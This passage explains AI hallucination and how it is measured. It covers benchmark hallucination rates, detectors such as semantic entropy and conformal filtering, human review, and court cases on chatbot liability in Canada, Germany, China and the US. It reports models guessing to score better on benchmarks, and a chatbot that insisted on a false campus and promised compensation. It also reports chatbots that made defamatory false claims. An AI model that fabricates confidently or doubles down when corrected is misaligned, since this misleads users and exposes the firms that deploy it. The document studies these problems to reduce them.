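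Some evaluations now penalize false statements. In a test of legal work from the company Harvey, a material hallucination reduces the credit for an otherwise perfect document to zero, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models. The firm's overall index gives accuracy on factual questions a weight of 10 percent and avoiding guesses a weight of 5 percent, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers and would guess right on a tenth of the rest. Guessing whenever it didn't know would raise its accuracy to 64 percent and add 0.4 points to its index score, but it would lose all 5 points for not guessing.

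### What a 59 percent "hallucination rate" means

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 percent. The figures come from 3,000 factual questions in fields such as health, law and business, and the rate has an unusual denominator:

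$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so it can be high for a model that is rarely wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong. Those errors make up somewhat more than half of the 21 percent it doesn't answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate.

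A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, either. The third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. A model that answered one question in five and declined nearly all the others would also have a low rate.

The net score is a better summary, and it has risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version that left out questions that had become too easy.

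OpenAI's own figures look very different. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figure on OpenAI's website then changed to 2 percent and later back to 4.2. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. A lender that compared 4.2 percent from one brochure with 59 percent from another would learn almost nothing about which model to rent.

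For the lender, the benchmark mainly indicates what a model might do when the search fails and it has to rely on memory. Argon's 4 percent is encouraging on that point, but the lender should still test the chatbot by asking about fees that are not in the documents and counting how often it invents one.

### Asking twice

Telling a model to answer only when it is confident doesn't work reliably. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the SimpleQA questions and told them what credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more when the stakes were higher. But at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

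The researchers also tested a simple safeguard. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the model abstains. These are the results without any stated penalty, with the wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Right, asked once | Wrong, asked once | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
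|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones. That is a good trade-off for a firm that is held responsible for false statements. But accuracy fell for every model, which explains why developers have been slow to adopt such checks.

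The questions are deliberately obscure, so the lender shouldn't expect the same percentages on questions about car-loan fees. It can measure its own percentages by running the check on the 1,000 fee questions it has already graded.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy extends this idea to more than two answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes a version that needs only the text of the answers:

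1. Send the model the same question $K$ times, with its random draw switched on.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, and compute

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\ln p_k$$

where $M$ is the number of groups.

4. Withhold or flag the answer if $H$ is above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

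Suppose the lender asks about the late fee ten times. Seven answers give 35 dollars in various wordings, two give 25 and one gives 40. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The answers have to be grouped by meaning, because otherwise "35 dollars" and "the fee is $35" would count as disagreement. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations. That seems risky for fees, since "the late fee is 25 dollars" and "the late fee is 35 dollars" are similar sentences.

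In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for entropy that ignored meaning, and it would be 50 percent for guessing.

The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned from an old web page in its training data that the fee is 25 dollars, all ten answers may be 25 dollars, and the entropy will be zero. *HalluScan* therefore overstates what the method shows when it says that low entropy suggests factual grounding. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that the detector depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it has no access to the facts. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents it as a detector of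 only one kind of hallucination, confabulations, which are answers that the model makes up.

The method also requires more computation, because ten samples take ten times as much as one answer and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further checks.

### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Two kinds of detector avoid the repeated sampling. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to each token as it writes. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and highest uncertainty over a single answer into a score. On eight question sets and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers. If that holds for fee questions, the lender could get most of the benefit of semantic entropy while paying for only one answer, provided the company it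 rents the model from returns the token probabilities.

If it doesn't, the lender could run the finished answer through a separate open-weight model and use that model's probabilities. But those probabilities measure how likely the text is under the second model, which has no information about the lender's fees unless someone supplies it.

The other kind is a probe on the model's activations. As *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains, researchers measure semantic entropy the slow way on many questions, label each result high or low, and train the probe to predict the label. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that such probes work across various models and tasks. Because they imitate semantic entropy, they presumably miss the same consistent errors. Earlier experiments found that activations reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject more than whether the answer is true. A firm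 that rents its model can't use probes because it has no access to the activations.

### Dropping doubtful claims until an error rate holds

The detectors above give a score, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a score is too high. Conformal methods set this threshold so that a stated error rate holds under certain assumptions. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies them to the separate claims within an answer.

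Suppose the lender wants at least 90 percent of its chatbot's answers to contain no false claims. It collects 99 past questions and answers, splits each answer into claims, and gives every claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with it. Staff then mark each claim true or false. For each answer $i$, the lender records $r_i$, the highest score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold $\hat q$. From then on, the chatbot deletes every claim that scores $\hat q$ or lower.

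In general, with $n$ graded answers and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest $r_i$, and the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true})\;\geq\;1-\alpha$$

A new answer's highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking with those from the 99 old answers, so it scores above the 90th at most 10 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the threshold will then be high and the chatbot will delete most of what it wrote. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, most of the original text survived at guarantees of 80 to 90 percent.

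The main assumption is that new questions come from the same source as the graded ones, so that their order makes no difference. This assumption fails if the lender launches a new loan or changes its fees. The staff's markings must also be correct. The guarantee is an average over all questions. If nine-tenths of questions were about fees and the rest about hardship, and the answers were free of errors for 95 percent of fee questions but only 45 percent of hardship questions, the overall figure would be 90 percent.

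Deleting a claim can also make the others misleading. Suppose the chatbot writes "You can repay early without a charge. This doesn't apply in the first year." If the second sentence scores too low and is deleted, a customer in her first year sees only that she can repay without a charge. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with a related problem by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

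An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, so judging the guarantee also requires knowing how much text remains. A 90 percent target is also modest for a chatbot that is already right about fees 97 percent of the time. To aim for one bad answer in 1,000, the lender would need at least 999 graded answers, because with fewer the method deletes every claim.

### Checking the answer against the source

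Unlike the last three methods, a source checker compares the answer with the fee schedule. It splits the answer into claims and uses a second model to check whether the cited passage supports each one. It can catch the consistent 25-dollar error that semantic entropy misses, because the passage lists 35 dollars, but it can't detect that a passage is out of date.

Ordinary software handles amounts and dates better than a second model does. A rule can extract every dollar figure from an answer about late fees and block the answer if any of them isn't $35. Better still, the chatbot could leave a blank for software to fill in from the fee schedule, which would prevent the model from inventing a fee, though it might still pick the wrong one.

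Policies with conditions need more elaborate rules. Suppose a lender waives the late fee if the payment arrives within 10 days of the due date and the customer has had no other late payment in the past year. A programmer can write this policy as a logical formula. If the chatbot tells a customer who paid 12 days late that she owes nothing, software can show that the answer contradicts the policy. Amazon Web Services sells such a tool and advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which doesn't guarantee a minimum. The software checks the logic exactly, but a language model must first translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and it can make mistakes.

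### What one checker does to 10,000 answers

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 3 percent are false. A checker catches 80 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Passed | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

If the lender withholds every answer the checker flags, customers see 9,275 answers, of which 60, or 0.65 percent, are false. This reduces the error rate by more than three-quarters. But only a third of the flagged answers are false, and 485 customers who would have received a correct answer get none.

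The assumed checker is better than many real ones. A detector with semantic entropy's average score of 0.79 would catch about 31 percent of the false answers if it flagged 5 percent of the true ones, assuming that the scores it gives true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. About 2.2 percent of the answers customers saw would still be false. If the checker matched the rates that asking twice achieved for GPT-5, about 1.1 percent would be false, but the chatbot would withhold nearly 1,400 true answers.

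If only 0.3 percent of the chatbot's answers were false, the same checker would flag about 520 answers, and fewer than 1 in 20 of those would actually be false. The lender might then prefer a higher threshold for flagging answers, which would miss more false ones, or a checker limited to amounts and dates.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If its misses were independent of the first checker's and it caught 80 percent of the remaining 60 errors, 12 would be left. If both rely on the same language model, they may misread the same sentences, and nearly all 60 could get through.

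### People who check the answers

The lender could have staff review the 725 flagged answers. At two minutes each, this would take about 24 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. If the reviewers caught and corrected 90 percent of the false answers they saw, customers would still see 84 false answers in 10,000, 24 missed by the reviewers and 60 missed by the checker. That is 24 more than if the lender withheld every flagged answer, but every customer would get a reply.

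Whether reviewers catch 90 percent depends on the task, and the evidence from other fields is discouraging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

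How much a human reviewer helps probably depends a good deal on whether the reviewer can look up the answer, as with a late fee, or must use judgment, as with a mammogram. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better. A reviewer with the current fee schedule open is better than the chatbot at stating fees, but may add little to an answer about the tax treatment of a loan.

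Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7 percent of the targets when they appeared in half of the images, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent of them. Staff who read all the chatbot's answers would be looking for 3 false answers in every 100. A third of the answers the checker flags are false, so reviewers who read only those have fewer answers to read and can spot the false ones more easily.

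The lender can also change how people review answers. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the recommendation. They also liked these designs least. The lender could have reviewers enter the fee from the schedule before the screen shows the chatbot's answer. Planting known false answers among those they review would show how well this works.

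Review helps the customer in the conversation only if it happens before she gets the answer, so a chatbot that replies within seconds would have to tell her that a member of staff will get back to her. Reviewing answers the next day is still worthwhile, because the lender can write to the people it misinformed and fix the cause. Leaving the checking to the user doesn't work well. A borrower may have no way to check. Magesh and Surani present their results as evidence about lawyers' duty to verify AI output, and at an error rate of at least one in six, a lawyer has to check every answer, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

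### What the lender can add without its provider

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sorts hallucination detectors by whether they need the model's probabilities or only its answers. This distinction also determines which safeguards a firm can use with a rented model.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Available with a rented model? | Errors it tends to miss |
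|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The firm's documents | Yes | Wrong or outdated passages; answers that ignore the passage |
| Asking twice, semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Yes, at several times the cost | Errors the model makes every time |
| One-pass uncertainty score | Token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them | Confident errors |
| Probe | Activations | No | Confident errors |
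| Conformal filter | Repeated answers and a graded sample | Yes | Errors on new kinds of question |
| Source checker | The cited passages and a second model | Yes | Errors in the source itself |
| Rules for amounts and policies | Structured fees and policies | Yes | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Human review | Trained staff and time | Yes | Plausible or rare errors |

Only the provider can change the training that makes a model guess, although a lender can choose a model that guesses less. The lender can set up every other safeguard it needs for fee questions itself. The cheapest, a rule that compares amounts with the fee schedule, is probably also the most effective.

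However, several of these safeguards depend on the same document. If the lender raises its late fee from 35 to 40 dollars but nobody updates the schedule, retrieval supplies the old fee, repeated answers all give it, and it passes both the source check and the rule. A reviewer who looks up the fee in the schedule also finds 35 dollars.

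## Who answers when a firm's chatbot says something false?

Suppose the lender's chatbot tells a customer that paying late on her car loan costs 25 dollars, and the lender then charges her the 35 dollars in her contract. Some courts would ask how careful the lender had been. Others have treated an AI system's answer as the firm's own statement, in which case the lender's care may not matter, even if it installed every safeguard it could afford and this was the only wrong answer that got through. Few courts have ruled on this, mostly in small or preliminary cases.

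### Air Canada's refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in the answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week for a refund of the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline wouldn't pay.

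Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which treated it as negligent misrepresentation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lists what a customer must prove: the firm owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss.

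Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The phrase is his, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The airline also said that the correct policy was on its website, but Rivers replied that it hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. A defense based on contract terms failed because the airline never produced the terms.

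Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid 979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. Moffatt therefore got the discount the chatbot had described, although Rivers based the award on carelessness, not on a binding promise.

Rivers had little evidence about that carelessness. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, since Moffatt consulted it 19 days before ChatGPT was released. An airline that brought test results and a record of its safeguards might have done better under the same legal standard.

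### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

Aesthetify, a German company, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors are physicians who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training. According to the company, a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own texts, which contained no such claim.

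A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Aesthetify a warning letter, and the company immediately switched the chatbot off. It then had the contractor instruct the chatbot to answer such questions neutrally and add a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. But it refused to sign a promise to pay a penalty if the error recurred, so the association sued under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on May 12, 2026.

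Aesthetify's main defense was that the chatbot worked autonomously. Nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, bad training data or missing safeguards had caused the error, so the company argued that the answers weren't its own conduct. The court attributed them to Aesthetify even though the cause of the error was unclear, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could steer it, as the quick repair showed. The judges compared the chatbot to a program that drafts contracts from customers' answers. The Federal Court of Justice had attributed that program's output to its operator in 2021.

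The company also argued it couldn't have foreseen the error. The court held that foreseeability would matter only if someone else had broken the law and Aesthetify had failed to prevent it, but here the company had broken the law directly. In any case, the judges thought the company should have foreseen the error, because people considering cosmetic treatment obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications. It could easily have added the filter before launch.

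Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court knew of no evidence for this, and thought many people trust computer-generated answers because they consider machines less error-prone than humans. It added that a company would hardly install a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

The court prohibited the false claims, set a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each future culpable violation, and ordered the company to pay 260 euros for the warning letter. Repairing the chatbot wasn't enough, because German courts presume that a violation may recur until the firm signs a promise to stop, backed by a penalty. The judges left open whether a firm is also responsible for errors that users provoke with leading questions. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according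 to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### Google's summaries and Grok's post

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when users typed the name of a Munich publishing house. The AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results, then began with "Yes". According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into hidden subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never happened, and often changed its name. Much of this came from material about other companies, and the first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

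The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they filed through its online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text. The overview eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction that the two publishers wanted. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for linked pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, since nobody could check the whole web in advance. Google asked for the same treatment, but the court refused because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google could compare such a text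 with its sources and that people could use the internet without it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the judges added, the publishers might have no one to sue, since they couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages for claims those pages didn't contain.

Google's lawyers said that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can be liable for a false front-page claim even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read no further. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

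The court required no proof of fault. It left open whether the duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because Google had received a complaint and hadn't checked the text against its sources. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because they hadn't shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false, and the other because the statement didn't appear in either overview. Since the proceedings were preliminary, a full trial could end differently.

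Another German court took a different view four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI-generated search answers about imitation perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, reports that the judges rejected the trademark and unfair competition claims. They thought users see such answers as summaries of other people's websites, for which the search engine only provides the technical framework. Grünecker finds this reasoning closer to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries, and worries that the Munich approach could lead companies to suppress too much.

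The Munich view is more convincing when no linked page contains the false claim, because then only the search company could have produced it. The Berlin view makes more sense when the summary accurately repeats what a website says, but it would be little help to a lender whose chatbot answers questions about the lender's own fees.

A third German decision concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users of the social network X from its own account. In August 2025 it listed Campact, a German campaign organization, among groups that depend heavily on public money. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI submitted nothing to support the claim. The regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction without a hearing. According to LG Hamburg (2025), xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account it operated. The court rejected the idea that people don't take an AI's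 posts as factual claims. Grok described its answers as fact-based, which would lead users to give them more weight. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, a case tracker entry, does not indicate whether the decision is final.

### A chatbot that told its user to sue

In June 2025 a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about a campus and, when he objected, insisted that the campus existed. It offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he supplied details from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

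He lost, and neither side appealed. The judgment wasn't public in February 2026, when two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons analyzed the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). A detailed newspaper report by Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over generative AI 'hallucination'"), also describes the court's reasoning.

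The court first held that the offer of compensation didn't bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't act as anyone's agent, that the company hadn't used the chatbot to communicate an offer, and that the user couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. The court then rejected strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable without fault. It classified the chatbot as a service, reasoned that the provider couldn't adequately foresee or control its output, and worried about burdening a young industry. The user therefore had to show that the company was at fault.

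To decide this, the court distinguished three duties. A provider must strictly prevent content that the law prohibits. It must tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and warn them at the moment of use where someone's safety or property is at stake. It must also take its industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate. The court found no fault because the company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval. The user also gave no evidence that the answer had caused him to miss an application or lose money.

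Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the newspaper, says the difference is between results and means. A provider breaches its duty whenever its chatbot produces illegal content, but it is in breach over an inaccurate answer only if it failed to make a reasonable effort to prevent it.

The court gave weight to the fact that a provider can't, in practice, check a general chatbot's answers on every subject. A lender whose chatbot answers questions about one fee schedule can't make that argument so easily. The judges also said that providers would have to meet higher standards in fields such as healthcare and psychological counseling. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, expects Chinese courts to demand more from companies the more control they have and the more they profit.

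### American defamation cases

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision by June 2026 on a firm whose website chatbot misinformed consumers the way Aesthetify's did. But American courts have begun to deal with AI output that damages someone's reputation.

In one of these cases, ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon learned that the claim was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI had warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The court also found that Walters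 hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, given its efforts to reduce errors, and that the answer hadn't harmed him, because its only reader didn't believe it.

Walters had an unusually weak case on harm. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers canceled contracts as a result. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A reader who searches for a contractor or musician may never learn that the summary was wrong, so the reasoning in Walters' case might not help Google much.

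In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects internet companies from liability for information that other people provide, but it is a weak defense for text that a company's own model composed. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

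### What care, warnings and corrections achieve

The differences between the rulings come partly from what the claimants had to prove, as this comparison shows.

| Case | Legal basis | The firm's own statement? | Did care matter? | Did warnings or links help? | Did a later correction help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Yes, but the airline offered no evidence of it | No | No, the loss had already occurred |
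| Hamm | Misleading commercial practice | Yes | No | No | No, without an undertaking |
| Munich | Damage to a company's reputation | Yes | No | No | No, without an undertaking |
| Hamburg | Damage to an association's reputation | Yes, by adoption | No | Not an issue | The post was still online |
| Hangzhou | Negligence | The promise wasn't | Yes | Yes | Not decisive |
| Georgia | Defamation | Not decisive | Yes | Yes | Not decisive |

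Under a negligence test, better safeguards directly improve a firm's defense. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows how. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Courts rarely calculate this, but the lender can. Its chatbot answers 100,000 questions about fees a year and gets about 3,000 wrong. If a tenth of the customers who get a wrong answer act on it and lose $10 each, the yearly harm is $3,000. A rule that checks every amount against the fee schedule might cost $2,000 a year and prevent nearly all of that harm, so leaving it out would be careless. Having staff read all 100,000 answers, at two minutes each and $30 an hour, would cost $100,000. A lender that installed the rule but not the full review could reasonably claim to have taken care,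 and a customer who received one of the few remaining wrong answers might get no compensation.

That calculation makes no difference when a court attributes the statement to the firm and the claimant wants an injunction. A single false answer is a violation, whether the chatbot is wrong once in 30 answers or once in 30,000. Safeguards do make a violation less likely. They also matter after an injunction, because the Hamm court's fines apply only to culpable violations. A firm that had installed a reliable filter could argue that a further error wasn't its fault.

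DLA Piper slightly overstates the position when it sees signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots say. Rivers found Air Canada careless, and the German courts in these cases ordered companies to stop making false statements, not to compensate anyone who had relied on them. German law generally requires fault before a firm has to pay damages, so a German customer who lost money through a chatbot's answer couldn't rely on the Hamm judgment alone to get it back.

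Warnings helped providers of general-purpose chatbots, whose users were using a tool that openly made mistakes. They are less likely to help a firm whose chatbot answers questions about the firm's own business, because the firm presents the chatbot as a place to get that information. But the Munich judges noted that the overview itself gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have carried some weight. For the lender, "AI can make mistakes" is probably too vague. A notice next to each amount telling the customer where to find the fee in her contract would give her a realistic way to check it.

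Schneier and Sanders would hold firms responsible for what their AI says, just as they are for what their human employees say. Otherwise, they argue, a firm could save money by replacing its staff with AI and also escape liability. They accept that some AI services would then become unprofitable. The strongest argument for the Hangzhou approach is that nobody can yet prevent every false statement, so strict liability could also drive out useful services that are only occasionally wrong. That argument is stronger for free, general-purpose chatbots than for the lender's, since the lender profits from its chatbot and has the correct fees in its own files.

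### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm without proving carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The text of the law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's system, or substantially modifies it, can also count as the manufacturer.

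Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a man that he can safely combine two medicines, and he ends up in the hospital:

1. He presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and his hospital records. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, for example test results and logs. It must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
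2. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the defendant discloses it but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. He doesn't have to explain how the model works.

So a model's opacity can work against its manufacturer. Warnings provide limited protection, because they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract can't exclude the liability either. In most member states, manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about hallucinations, which developers have known about for years.

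It is less clear when a false answer amounts to a defect. The directive's recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it printed dangerous health advice. An Austrian reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for about three hours after a column recommended two to five hours instead of minutes. A provider might argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. The man in the example would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer. That seems the better argument, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

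The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and destruction of data that people don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy, discrimination or damage to reputation, and companies can't claim. None of the claimants in the Canadian, German and Chinese rulings could have used it. The European Commission had proposed similar help with evidence for people who sue over negligent use of AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

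### The lender's 25-dollar answer

The customer who paid late after the chatbot quoted 25 dollars has lost only money, so the directive doesn't help her. Under the test in the Air Canada case, her claim depends on what she would have done if the chatbot had given the right figure. If she couldn't have paid on time anyway, the wrong answer cost her nothing. If she had the money and paid late because 25 dollars seemed acceptable, she could argue for the 10-dollar difference, or even for the whole fee, since she would otherwise have paid on time.

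The lender would point to its contract, which lists the fee as 35 dollars. This is a better defense than Air Canada's link, because the customer signed the contract and the lender can produce it. But the lender set up the chatbot so that customers wouldn't have to search their contracts, and a judge might well find that the customer was reasonable to believe the chatbot's answer.

To show that it took care, the lender would need its test results, the rule that checks amounts, and the log of this conversation. If the model's error got past the rule in an unforeseeable way, the lender has a fair chance of winning. If the lender raised the fee from 25 to 35 dollars in June and forgot to update the schedule, it has almost no chance, because an employee made an ordinary mistake and every safeguard contained the same error. A supplier's error is unlikely to excuse the lender either. The Hamm court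 held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work. The lender could recover its costs from the provider only if their contract or the law allowed it.

Honoring the lower figure would often be sensible. Even if all 3,000 wrong answers a year were 10 dollars too low and every customer then paid late, this would cost the lender 30,000 dollars, probably less than defending one serious lawsuit. The lender would need a different policy for larger amounts, such as the sum required to pay off a loan.

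In Germany, a consumer association could sue before any customer had lost money. The lender could correct the chatbot the same day, but it would normally also have to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the chatbot misquoted the late fee again. Signing would be risky with a model that gives the wrong figure in 3 of 50 identical requests. It would be safer if ordinary software inserted the amount from the fee schedule and someone updated the schedule whenever the fee changed.

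## Can the law require an AI system to be truthful?

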